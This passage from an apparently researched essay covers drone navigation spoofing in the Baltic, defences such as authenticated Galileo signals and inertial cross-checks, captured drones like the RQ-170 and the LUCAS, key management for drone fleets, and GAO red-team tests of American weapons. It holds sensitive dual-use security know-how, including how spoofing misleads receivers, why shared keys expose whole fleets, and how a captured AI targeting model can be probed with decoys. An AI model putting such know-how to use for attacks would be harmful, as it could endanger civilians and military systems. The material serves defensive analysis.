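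Spoofing without any chosen destination could do it too. Suppose a drone is flying north, *b* kilometres east of the border, and false signals displace it by *s* kilometres in a random direction. The chance that it ends up across the border is

$$P = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{b}{s}\right)$$

If drones fly a route 30 kilometres from the border and are displaced 60 kilometres in a random direction, one in three will come down across the border. The other two thirds will come down in Russia, where they do not concern NATO governments. A string of drones in the Baltic states would therefore look like a deliberate pattern even if Russia did not care where they went.

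Ukraine claims more than that. Sybiha blamed "Russian electronic warfare deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". Höller called this the strongest public confirmation yet that Moscow redirects drones towards its neighbours. Taken literally, though, Sybiha claimed only that Russia pushes the drones away from its ports, which any defender would try to do. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, went further, saying Russia deliberately redirects the drones into the Baltic states as part of a propaganda campaign. Sybiha said investigations had proved Russia responsible, but in late May a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that an investigation was still trying to find out how Russia was doing it.

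Russia denies steering the drones. It accuses the Baltic states of letting Ukraine attack through their airspace, and its ambassador warned at the United Nations that Russia would fire back if Ukraine launched drones from the Baltic states. The Baltic states and Ukraine say Ukraine has no such permission. Russia also regularly denies interfering with satellite navigation, which is hard to believe because the interference has been traced to Kaliningrad and several neighbouring governments have measured it.

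A senior Swedish military source gave Reuters a different explanation. He said Ukraine deliberately flies its drones close to the Baltic border and uses it as a kind of shield, because Russia does not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine's foreign ministry denied this and said Ukraine chooses routes that minimise the danger to its allies. The Swedish account is compatible with Russian interference, which would be more likely to push a drone across the border if its route were already close. In the example above, moving the route from 30 to 10 kilometres from the border raises the chance of a crossing from 33% to 45%, while moving it beyond 60 kilometres removes the risk.

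Russian interference very probably sent many of these drones off course. Russia may also have steered some of them deliberately, which would not require fine control because a country is a large target. It had a motive, since every stray drone puts pressure on Ukraine to stop launching them, but that is not evidence that it did so. The wreckage held by the Baltic states might contain flight logs that would settle at least some cases.

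### Ukraine's spoofing of Russian drones

Ukraine uses the same methods. Reuters reports that both sides widely use jamming and spoofing devices against enemy drones and missiles, and Ukrainian interference was one reason Russia put Starlink terminals on its drones. Ukraine's air force has long reported Russian drones that disappear without being shot down, and in 2024 a number of Russian Shaheds flew into Belarus, Russia's ally. The usual explanation was that the drones had gone off course under Ukrainian interference, and few people concluded that Ukraine had chosen to attack Belarus. Interference is also worth considering as an explanation when Ukrainian drones come down in Latvia.

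### From June to December 2026

The incursions continued after May. By late June, according to Tricarico's *Drohnenangriffe in baltischen Staaten* (2026), warning apps were going off almost daily in the Baltic states. In August, *Россия блокирует сигнал GPS в Балтийском море* (2026), from the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал, reported that the interference was also keeping Russian civilian ships in the Baltic from navigating normally. BlackSeaNews' *Від Балтійського до Чорного моря* (2026) describes a map for 3 November that shows interference along almost all of NATO's eastern edge, from the Baltic to the Black Sea.

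On the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports alerts in all three Baltic countries, including one for Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people. Nobody was hurt. NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Dozens of objects, probably weather balloons, had also appeared from the direction of Belarus.

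Eleven days later, Russian Telegram channels claimed that Ukrainian drones had reached Kaliningrad, and some people said they had come through Lithuania. *Expert says Kaliningrad drone reports grew beyond evidence* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that Lithuania's crisis centre had detected nothing in the country's airspace. Lithuanian officials said that widely shared photographs of the fires came from Iran, according to *Russia tied its Kaliningrad drone scare to Lithuania* (Zoria, 2026).

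On 27 November a drone briefly crossed Latvia's eastern border. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reports that Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which came back without anyone establishing where the intruder had come from. Reuters' *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026) also calls it unidentified. After nine months of incidents, Latvia could not say whose drone it was or whether anyone had diverted it.

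### Encrypted and authenticated signals

Much of the public evidence on defences comes from Jammertest, the exercise in ESA's report. Every September, Norwegian authorities transmit hundreds of jamming and spoofing attacks around the Arctic village of Bleik and let outsiders bring equipment to test. The 2025 event drew 360 people from 120 organisations, according to heise's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025). ESA describes simple receivers there as "constantly fooled", with phones placing their owners in lakes and smart watches showing the wrong time.

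Military GPS and Galileo's Public Regulated Service, which is for governments, use encrypted signals. An enemy without the key cannot generate these signals but can still jam them, or capture and rebroadcast them. Rebroadcasting genuine signals, which engineers call meaconing, resembles replaying a recorded order. Secret keys also raise the same difficulty that left the Predator's video open to anyone, because an army that expects to lose thousands of drones over enemy territory must either put a key in each one or leave them on civil signals.

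Since July 2025 Galileo has also let civil users check its navigation message, which gives each satellite's time and orbit. ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026) explains that the service is free and that many receivers need only new software. Galileo broadcasts the message with a tag, then reveals the key for checking that tag about half a minute later. It can't share one secret key with everybody in advance, as a command station does with a weapon, because anyone with a receiver could then forge messages. The receiver stores the message until the key arrives, confirms that the key is Galileo's and then checks the tag. By then the key is useless to a forger, because receivers no longer accept new messages tagged with it. The receiver needs its own reasonably accurate clock to determine which messages are new.

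At Jammertest, ESA found that receivers with this service could tell genuine navigation messages from altered ones. However, a receiver computes distance from a message's arrival time, and a genuine message that arrives late still has a valid tag. *GNSS spoofing new security level*, by the receiver maker u-blox, adds that the service covers only Galileo, while modern receivers combine several satellite systems for accuracy. A receiver that mixes checked Galileo data with unchecked GPS data remains partly exposed to spoofing.

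Galileo's next service closes more of the gap by encrypting the part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) describes the service's first outdoor trial, on 16 September 2026. Five satellites transmitted the new signal for two hours, and receivers at Jammertest used it to compute their position during spoofing. The result is promising, but it gives no success rate against different attacks, and official validation is not due until 2027. ESA expects the two services together to defeat "a wide range of spoofing attacks".

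Both services will be free to anyone, including the Russian army. If Russia puts suitable receivers in its drones, Ukraine's spoofing will become less effective.

### Antennas, motion sensors and cameras

Real satellite signals come from above and from many directions, whereas a ground transmitter's signals usually come from near the horizon. An antenna with several elements can therefore counter both jamming and spoofing by cancelling signals from suspicious directions. C4ISRNET reports that Ukraine's newer long-range drones carry such antennas. The antennas add cost and weight. The number of elements also limits how many directions an antenna can cancel at once, so a drone close to several transmitters gets less protection than one far from a single site.

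Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and the drone adds them up to work out how far it has moved since its last good fix. Nobody can jam that by radio, but the small errors add up too. Over short periods, a constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of

$$\frac{1}{2}at^2$$

An acceleration error of 0.001 m/s² puts the drone 45 metres off after five minutes and 180 metres off after ten. Heading matters more over longer flights, and an error of one degree puts a drone almost nine kilometres off course after 500 kilometres. Inertial navigation is therefore good for crossing a jammed area near a target but poor for a whole flight from Ukraine to the Gulf of Finland.

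Cameras can correct the drift by matching the ground below to stored images. Darkness, low cloud and snow make matching harder, and over open sea there is nothing to match. In April, Ukraine unveiled the Sichen, a long-range drone built to keep flying under electronic attack. C4ISRNET reports that newer drones of this kind carry cameras and inertial backups. No public test shows how well these drones navigate without satellites, but the continuing incursions suggest that at least the older ones can't do it.

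### Checking one source against another

A drone with several independent sources of position can reject a satellite position that contradicts the rest. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025) tested this idea on Android phones at Jammertest 2024, comparing satellite positions with data from wireless networks and the phones' motion sensors. A drone over hostile territory cannot rely on friendly networks, so it would need motion sensors and cameras. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes a method that checks the satellite signals themselves for signs of interference. Its developers set the alarm thresholds with data from Stanford and then tried them on the Norwegian attacks, which is a fairer test than tuning and testing on the same data.

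A false satellite position is hardest to detect when it shifts slowly. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which Norwegian engineers took about 40 minutes to shift a test site's reported location into the sea. An alarm triggered only by sudden jumps could miss such a slow shift. Comparing the satellite position with inertial navigation works better, but the alarm has to tolerate the inertial system's drift. If that drift can reach two kilometres, a false position one kilometre out may not trigger the alarm.

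How a receiver behaves after an attack also matters. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) reports that an inexpensive receiver at Jammertest 2024 gave a false time and place but returned to normal soon after the spoofing ended. Such a quick recovery is welcome in a car, but in a weapon it could restore permission to attack too soon, as Oktenli warned. According to techntrek (2026), a personal blog that relays manufacturers' own claims, the receiver maker u-blox designed one of its products more cautiously, to protect the integrity of the position even if that means sometimes giving none.

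Shepard and colleagues proposed a simple test for civil drones in 2012. A laboratory would run four standard attacks on a navigation system, which would pass if each attack either had no effect or set off an alarm. They would have required this only of drones over 18 pounds, which would have exempted the ten-pound Hornet Mini they had just hijacked. Weight is a poor criterion for deciding which weapons need such a test. An alarm is also not enough for a weapon, because knowing that a position is false does not reveal the true one, so the weapon also needs a safe way to continue without knowing its true position.

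The weapon could keep a running estimate of how wrong its position might be and compare that error with the distance to the nearest place it must not hit. A drone 30 kilometres from Latvia with a possible error of nine kilometres could carry on to its target. If the possible error grew to 35, it would have to turn away from the border or make its warhead safe. Ukraine would lose some strikes, and Russia could trigger the rule by jamming, but fewer live warheads would reach Latvian towns. The estimate would have to come from the motion sensors and cameras alone, because a successfully spoofed satellite receiver reports a small error. A drone that included the receiver's figure would calculate that it was safely over Russia all the way to the depot.

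## Captured drones: the RQ-170, the Shahed and the LUCAS

When a drone comes down in hostile territory, the enemy can recover its software, keys and stored data as well as its airframe. Armies have for years copied drones captured from each other. There is much less public evidence that anyone has used a captured drone to take command of others.

### Iran's claim to have spoofed the RQ-170

On 4 December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought down an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American stealth drone made by Lockheed Martin. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2011) reported that, according to an American government source, the drone had been flying for the CIA. Iranian television later showed the drone almost intact, with a dent in the left wing and banners hiding its underside.

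Iran first said it had shot the drone down, and later that it had landed it by electronic attack. The fullest Iranian account is in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, which quotes an unnamed engineer working on the captured aircraft. He said Iranian specialists had cut the drone's communications and falsified its satellite position, so that it landed at Kashmar, 225 kilometres inside Iran, while its own navigation placed it at its base in Afghanistan. He said the specialists had learned from simpler American drones captured earlier and had not needed to break into the command link.

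American officials blamed a malfunction. They said the operators lost control of the drone over western Afghanistan, and that it glided into Iran and crashed (Ferran, 2011, *Obama*). A Pentagon spokesman saw no sign of "hostile activity of any kind". President Obama asked for the drone back, and an Iranian general refused.

The distance is just about compatible with a glide. Dawn puts the RQ-170's usual height at about 15 kilometres. Its glide ratio is secret, but if it travels 15 kilometres forward for each kilometre of height it loses, it can cover

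$$15 \times 15 = 225\ \text{km}$$

That is the whole distance from the border to Kashmar, so the glide would have had to begin near the border and run almost straight. If the engine kept running for a while after the operators lost control, the drone would not have had to glide as far.

The officials and analysts who spoke to Dawn also argued that something on the RQ-170 must have broken, because its software should have flown it back to base when the link failed, and it never arrived. This is a good argument against simple jamming but a poor one against spoofing, which Iran had not yet claimed. A drone relies on its navigation system to find its way home, so if that system had been given a false position, the lost-link routine could have worked as designed and still delivered the aircraft to Iran.

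Outside experts mostly thought spoofing an RQ-170 was possible in theory but very hard in practice. UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran’s GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*, a repost of a *Wired* article, quotes the GPS specialist Richard Langley, who said it depended on whether the receiver would fall back on civil signals. Nobody outside the programme knew whether it would. Todd Humphreys, who ran the White Sands test the following June, doubted the engineer's credibility. The engineer had blamed the damaged underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two landing sites. Humphreys called that "nonsense", because anyone who could control the drone's position so precisely could have controlled its height too. Even so, the intact capture "remains something of a mystery", according to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of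 UAVs* (2012).

As with the drones in the Baltic, a flight log could settle much of this. Iran has had the RQ-170 since 2011 and would gain considerable prestige by publishing a log that showed spoofing, but none is public. The American account relies on officials' statements. A malfunction is probably the better explanation, partly because Iran changed its story and partly because the RQ-170 was a new type with few aircraft in service. However, a malfunction doesn't easily explain why the airframe was nearly undamaged.

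### Copied shapes and working technology

Iran has built several aircraft using what it learned from the captured RQ-170. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Who Copied Who* lists the descendants as the Shahed-171 Simorgh, a full-sized jet, and the smaller, piston-engined Shahed-191 Saeqeh. The Shahed-136, which Russia fires at Ukrainian cities, is not one of them, although many people assume it is because of the shared name.

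The first copy Iran displayed was a crude fake, according to industry sources cited in Fox News' *Iran's drone clone latest in long line of fakes, experts say*. Iran later announced that a scaled-down version had flown, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Asserts Copied RPA Has Flown* reported. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed into Israel, and Israeli officials called it a copy of the RQ-170. University of Plymouth's *THE DRONE SHOT DOWN BY ISRAEL WAS AN IRANIAN COPY* (2018), which excerpts a *Washington Post* story, notes that the military's spokesman could not confirm the exact model. CNN's *Israel* (2018) reported in April that Israeli investigators had concluded from the wreckage and flight path that the drone carried explosives for an attack.

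Iran can build a long-range, armed flying wing, but there is much less evidence that it has reproduced the RQ-170's internal systems. Nadimi (2016), in *Iran Shows Off Its Bounty of Crashed Drones and New UAVs*, judged that Iran was getting close to the RQ-170's aerodynamics but might be years from copying its electronics. The model on show had four bombs hanging underneath, which would have ruined its stealth. Douglas Barrie, an aerospace analyst interviewed in The Iran Primer's *Overview*, advised taking the claim of an equivalent aircraft with "a very substantial pinch of salt".

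Size also limits the copies. TWZ's *Iran’s RQ-170 Clone Crashes Suspiciously On 10th Anniversary Of The Real One* estimates the Shahed-191's wingspan at 7.3 metres, against roughly 11.6 for the original. If the proportions are the same, the copy has about a quarter of the internal volume:

$$\left(\frac{7.3}{11.6}\right)^3 \approx 0.25$$

A captor can identify the chips in a drone without being able to make them. Taimur Khan, who examines captured Iranian drones for the investigators Conflict Armament Research, said in *How Iran's American-style drones compare to US models* (Tollast, 2025) that Iran copies simple components such as servo motors but still needs smuggled foreign technology for inertial navigation.

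Iran did better with the ScanEagle, a small American surveillance drone. According to Nadimi, it built two versions, and one had been supporting Syrian government forces since 2013. That year Iran also presented a copy to a visiting Russian air force commander, so what one country learns from a captured drone may spread to others.

In April 2026 an American strike destroyed an Iranian copy of the RQ-170 on the ground. UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone* (2026) identifies it as the full-sized jet, but SOFX's *U.S. Strikes Destroy Iran’s Reverse-Engineered Copy of RQ-170 Stealth Drone* (2026) does not rule out that it was the smaller model.

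### From the Shahed-136 to the LUCAS

By then the United States was flying its own copy of an Iranian drone. American personnel had studied a captured Shahed-136, according to 10News' *US reverse-engineers captured Iranian drone, deploys new version to Middle East* (2026). The Arizona company SpektreWorks then built a lookalike for American forces to practise defending against, which it advertised as "reverse-engineered for authentic threat emulation". The military turned the same design into a weapon, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which costs about $35,000.

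The LUCAS was first used in combat on 28 February 2026, in the opening American strikes on Iran. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* reports that Iran responded with Shaheds, a few of which got through to the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American operation, called the LUCAS an Iranian design. "We took them back to America, made them better, and fired them right back," he said, according to the military news site Sandboxx.

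Whether the LUCAS is better than the Shahed depends on the job. Newdick (2026) reports in *U.S. Military's Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clone Is Getting Hivemind Swarming Capability* that the LUCAS is somewhat smaller and flies about half as far as the Shahed, whose range exceeds 1,600 kilometres. But some LUCAS drones carry satellite terminals, so an operator can redirect them in flight. Sandboxx cites a Ukrainian comparison that traces the Shahed's shape to a German drone of the 1980s, and British investigators who found that the Shahed's engine used stolen German technology.

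The Shahed was much easier to exploit than the RQ-170 because little of what made it valuable was secret. American engineers already had good electronics, and they took from Iran a cheap airframe and the idea of firing it in large numbers. By 17 March the Pentagon was planning mass production, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026).

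Two days after the LUCAS's debut, one was found almost intact in Iraq. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* describes a video of it lying in the desert, while NDTV's *Did US Kamikaze Drone Fail Mission?* adds the caveat "if this was indeed the LUCAS". The identification looks sound, as munitions specialists writing for OSMP (2026), an online catalogue of weapon photographs, recognised the type. They pointed out a white square that appeared to be a Starlink antenna and noted that LUCAS drones can also form a mesh network in flight. Elon Musk said the drone used only Starshield.

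If Iran or one of its allies obtained that drone, they could examine an American copy of the Shahed with an American radio system added. There is no public evidence that they did, or that anyone read its memory.

### Iran's other captures in 2026

In September, Iran's Revolutionary Guards picked up a Dive-LD, an American underwater drone made by Anduril, near the Strait of Hormuz. The US Navy said it had malfunctioned and was "dead in the water" when Iranian forces found it. Reuters' *Iran likely to reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* (2026) quotes a naval spokesman calling it a defective older model that carried no classified sonar or radar. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute thought Iranian engineers could certainly copy the mechanical parts, but said the software had built-in defences.

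At the end of October, Iran claimed to have recovered intact an MQM-170, a cheap target drone that gunners practise on. Trevithick (2026), in *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, suggests that one might be flown near Iran to provoke air defences into switching on so that other aircraft can study them. On 16 November the Guards' navy announced that it had captured its fourth intact MQM-170, and said it had disrupted the drone's controls and taken over its flight guidance, according to Bahtic (2026), in *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz*. By 6 December Iran's state broadcaster was reporting ten captured American drones of all types, in PressTV's *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (2026).

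Some of Iran's claimed successes were real. CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* (2026) reported in September that American officials had confirmed the loss of two MQ-1 drones. But the Dive-LD shows that Iran can hold an intact drone without having taken control of it. Four intact MQM-170s look like more than luck, unless many others crashed or the aircraft tends to come down gently when it loses contact. A cheap target drone may also have a weaker command link than a combat drone, since its designers had less reason to expect an attack on the link.

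If the Guards did land these aircraft by command, they may have learned from the first how to take the next, which would be far more serious than copying an airframe. Photographs of drones on the ground cannot prove that the Guards controlled them, but a recording of one manoeuvring under Iranian orders, or an American admission, could.

### What a captor can gain

| What the captor obtains | What it allows | Public evidence of use |
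|---|---|---|
| The design | Building similar drones | Strong: the LUCAS, the ScanEagle copies and the RQ-170's descendants |
| The parts list | Finding suppliers to buy from or cut off | Good: investigators trace components in captured Iranian drones |
| Knowledge of the radio link | Better jamming, and a search for weaknesses | Claimed by Iran but not demonstrated |
| Stored keys | Reading messages or forging orders | None |
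| Software and data | Studying missions and looking for flaws | Partial: Iran probably read some of the RQ-170's memory |
| The trained AI model | Copying its abilities and studying its mistakes | None |

The entry on software rests mainly on Iranian statements. According to Wynne's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh said in April 2012 that his experts had read the RQ-170's software and hard disks, and offered as proof that the drone had watched Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. This is weak proof, because Dawn had already reported the surveillance the previous December. Still, TWZ's *Iran Unveils Fleet of Combat Drones, Claims They’re Copies of Captured RQ-170* says it is clear that Iran accessed at least part of the drone's memory.

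Captured drones may now also contain trained AI models. The Pentagon has hired Shield AI to put its Hivemind software on the LUCAS so that one operator can direct a swarm. Newdick reports that flight tests were due to start in July, with a demonstration in the autumn. Shield AI had already sent hundreds of AI pilots for attack drones to Ukraine, and Russia has probably recovered some of them, damaged or intact.

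A captor with a working model can test it on thousands of pictures in a laboratory and note which ones it misidentifies. Every drone with that version has the same model, so a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. The captor then has some influence over the whole fleet without sending it any orders.

### Why copying a drone does not give command of others

American engineers can build something very like a Shahed, but that does not let them command Russia's Shaheds. In a well-designed system, the weapon accepts orders authenticated with a secret key, so its design can be public. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this principle in 1883, writing that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machine.

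Capturing one drone could lead to command of others in a few ways. The others may share its key. The captor may find a software flaw that lets him bypass the check on orders, and every drone running that software will have the flaw until the owner fixes it. Or the captured drone may belong to a network in which drones accept one another's messages. If LUCAS drones accept target reports from their neighbours, a captor with one drone's credentials could mislead the swarm without the commander's key, by sending reports that appear to come from a friendly drone.

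Shared keys are the easiest of these to measure. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, loses one, and the enemy extracts its key.

| | One key shared by 1,000 drones | A separate key for each drone |
|---|---|---|
| Other drones open to forged orders | 999 | 0 |
| The owner's repair | Put a new key in 999 drones | Stop trusting one drone |
| Proof needed to order all 1,000 at once | 16 bytes | 16,000 bytes |

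As with a broken signature algorithm, the owner cannot safely send a new key by radio unless each drone holds some other secret. Otherwise, a technician has to load the key by hand. At five minutes a drone, that takes about 83 hours for 1,000 drones, and the technician cannot reach drones in the air.

The owner also has to know that the key is gone. If each flight carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that the enemy obtains a drone with a readable key, and the whole fleet flies once, the chance of at least one such loss is

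$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

If all the drones share a key, the enemy has a 63% chance of being able to forge orders to every surviving drone, perhaps before anyone notices. Giving each drone its own key limits the enemy to impersonating the lost drone to the command station until the owner revokes that key.

Storing the separate keys is easy. A thousand 256-bit keys take up 32 kilobytes, and the station can even compute them when needed from one master key $K_0$ and each drone's number $i$:

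$$K_i = F(K_0, i)$$

Here $F$ is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards, so someone who has drone 417's key can't feasibly work out the master key or drone 418's key. The master key must never leave the station, and holding it makes the station a more valuable target.

The main drawback is that broadcasts are slow. A recall to all 1,000 drones needs 1,000 tags of 16 bytes, which take 13 seconds to send over the 9,600-bit link in the earlier example. A single ML-DSA-87 signature takes about four seconds, and it is shorter than the combined tags for any fleet of 290 or more drones, so the station should sign both software and orders meant for the whole fleet.

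Separate keys are harder to arrange for drones that communicate with each other, because 1,000 drones form 499,500 pairs. A reasonable compromise is to give each swarm of 20 a temporary key that expires when the mission ends. Losing one drone then puts the other 19 at risk for a few hours.

### Protecting a drone that the enemy may recover

Anti-tamper measures include encrypted memory, chips designed to resist key extraction, and sensors that detect someone opening the case. These delay an enemy, though one with a laboratory and several captured examples may eventually get past them. If the keys expire after a 12-hour mission and he needs three weeks to extract them, he can't use them to forge orders. He may still learn from the software, which stays in use longer than the keys. Anti-tamper measures also add cost and make repairs harder. A protected chip at, say, $500 would add under 2%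 to the price of a LUCAS but could double that of a small attack drone.

Erasing keys and software before capture is cheaper. When an American MQ-9 Reaper went down in the Black Sea in March 2023, its operators remotely wiped its sensitive software during the descent, according to two officials cited by CNN and relayed in Felstead's trade-press account. If the officials are right, the wipe worked because the link survived. The drone an enemy is most likely to capture may well be one that has lost its link, so it also needs an automatic trigger. If that trigger fires by mistake in flight, the drone can no longer check orders and the commander cannot recall it, which is a further reason to make the warhead safe before erasing anything.

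Self-destruction gives a captured drone's technology the most protection, but it is also the most dangerous option. Many classified systems can self-destruct, but Dawn could not establish whether the RQ-170 was one of them. The engineer who spoke to The Christian Science Monitor said the Guards knew it might be rigged to explode but were too excited to stay away. An explosion could have killed them and caused a crisis. The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* reports that American officials considered an airstrike or a commando raid on the wreck, either of which would have been an attack inside Iran over a single aircraft.

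A self-destruct charge also adds weight and can go off at the wrong time. With one false trigger in 10,000 flights, an army flying 5,000 drones a day would blow up one of its own every two days. An attack drone's warhead is not a reliable substitute. The LUCAS in Iraq was supposed to explode and evidently did not, and local people were soon handling it. A charge triggered by opening the case would be worse, since it could kill a child or a bomb-disposal technician, and the laws of war restrict booby-traps.

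In 2025 there were unconfirmed reports, largely from Russian social media, that Ukraine had put malicious software in drones that Russia was likely to capture and examine. If the reports are true, the aim would be to make captured drones riskier to study or reuse, and Ukrainian troops who recovered their own drones would need a safe way to handle them.

Storing nothing worth stealing on a drone avoids most of these dangers. The drone can carry a public key for checking orders, a private key that expires after the mission and only the maps it needs for that flight. If the US Navy's calm about the Dive-LD is sincere, it shows the benefit of this approach. The approach works best for a remotely piloted drone, because the valuable knowledge can stay at the base. But an autonomous weapon has to carry its target-recognition model, or it cannot work when the link fails.

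A cryptographic key can expire at the end of a mission, but the model on a captured drone cannot usefully do so. Its owner can train a replacement, but the new version may share many of the old one's mistakes, and retraining after every lost drone would be impractical. An army that fires such weapons by the thousand should assume that the enemy has a copy of the model, and give one to its own testers before the first launch.

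## What testers found when they attacked American weapon systems

Armies already use red teams, people who play the adversary, to attack their own weapons. American red teams have been breaking into American weapon systems for years. Their reports are mostly secret, so the best public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked GAO to review the subject.

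The auditors read test reports on weapons that red teams had attacked between 2012 and 2017. They chose at least one programme from each service and a mix of types, including aircraft, ships and communications systems. They also interviewed the military's test organisations, the NSA and nine programme offices, which manage the development and purchase of particular weapons.

A typical test took place late in a weapon's development and lasted from a few days to a few weeks. The test team tried to break into the system, widen its access and take control, while observers noted whether the weapon's operators detected the attack, responded and recovered. If the operators noticed nothing, the team told them about the attack so that it could still see how they responded. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers, from people with almost no organised skill to those who mount long, complex operations.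 The test teams mostly imitated the lower three.

### Full control in a day

Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to threaten its mission. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see their screens in real time and manipulate the system. One group of testers displayed a pop-up message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

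Between them, the test teams watched weapon systems, stopped them and at least partly directed them, which is more than almost any real enemy has done in the publicly known cases.

Most of the failures were ordinary, such as poor passwords, unencrypted internal traffic and known flaws that nobody had fixed. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such timings are a poor measure of security, because an enemy with months to spare doesn't care whether a password takes hours or days to guess. The objection is fair, and GAO kept the figure only to show how easy access had been.

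One system kept out remote users but not insiders, who have an account and physical access, or "near-siders", who have no account but can physically reach the equipment, such as a visitor touring a warship. This matters for autonomous weapons because technicians and contractors handle them before launch, and an enemy who recovers a drone has a near-sider's access with no time limit.

Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When testers rebooted a system to put it out of action, the operators did not suspect an attack, because the system often crashed anyway. On another system, the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so people had stopped looking at it. Several systems logged the intrusions, but nobody read the logs.

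Noticing an attack did not always help the operators. In one test they spotted the test team and tried to block it, but the team easily got around their efforts. In another, they needed outside help to restore the system.

### One flaw fixed out of twenty

One red team returned to a system in which an earlier assessment had found 20 flaws. The programme had corrected only one, and the team used the others to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution and blamed contractor error for the failure to put it in place.

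Repairing one flaw in twenty achieves almost nothing. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw in the time available, independently of the rest. With *n* flaws left, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

This gives 88% for 20 flaws and 86% for 19. Repairing half of the 20 lowers the figure only to 65%, while leaving a single flaw lowers it to 10%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the last few repairs, which a busy programme is most likely to put off.

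Weapon programmes have good reasons to delay security updates. A bad update to an aircraft, for example, can kill the crew. One programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular places. Until then, they operate with flaws that their owners, and possibly their enemies, know about.

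Secrecy slows repairs too. GAO found that officials who assessed flaws across many weapons could not share the specifics with other programmes, and that some of the people defending a system lacked the clearance to learn what was wrong with it. The rules make sense because an enemy could exploit a list of flaws, but designers who never hear of a flaw in one weapon may well repeat it in the next.

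### The objection that the tests were unrealistic

Some programme officials disputed the results. They said testers received more information and access than an enemy would have, and that a test was unrealistic if the programme office had to point out its own weaknesses. Test organisations and NSA officials replied that a real enemy does not face a test team's limits on time and money, and that the extra help lets a short test simulate a more capable attacker.

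The testers are right about information, since a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret, as Kerckhoffs argued. The officials have a better point about speed, because if the owner helped the two-person team, the one hour and one day it took do not predict how long an outsider would need.

Other limits made the tests less severe than a real attack. One team had only 41 hours with its system. Another could not attack a contractor's corporate network, even though the weapon used it. Several tests restricted or simulated the weapon's connections to other systems, and none of the test reports the auditors read covered counterfeit parts. Some officials said their systems were secure and listed the installed safeguards as evidence, but those systems had never been tested.

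The audit does not show that an enemy could take over nearly any American weapon in a day. The auditors named no systems and chose their examples for variety rather than at random. Many of the weapons were still in development, so engineers could have repaired the flaws before the weapons reached any unit. The tests also mostly reflect practices from before 2014, when the Pentagon began to take the problem more seriously. The public text does not establish whether "full control" of any system included the ability to fire it.

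An enemy's chance of success also depends on something a red team rarely measures:

$$P(\text{takeover}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{control once there}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it})$$

The tests provide some evidence about the second and third terms but very little about the first, the chance that an enemy can reach the system, because the owner had given the testers access. If the last two terms were 0.9 and 0.8, to use invented values, an enemy who could reach the system 2% of the time would succeed in 1.4% of attempts. One who could reach it half the time would succeed in 36%, and the same red-team report would be consistent with either rate.

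The study shows that the weapons' makers and owners were missing flaws that moderately skilled people could find in days.

### The record since 2018

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees such tests, had been reporting similar faults for years. The office's 2014 findings on more than 40 systems, summarised by Air & Space Forces Magazine, included weak passwords and out-of-date software that earlier technical testing could have caught. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reported that by the 2018 fiscal year red teams were finding the Pentagon's networks harder to breach. The office still judged that the defences were not improving faster than the abilities of the Pentagon's adversaries.

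In a March 2021 follow-up, the auditors found that the contracts they reviewed left out security requirements or stated them unclearly, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress*. Contractors build what the contract specifies, so a red team that tests the weapon years later can only report that it lacks protections the contract never required.

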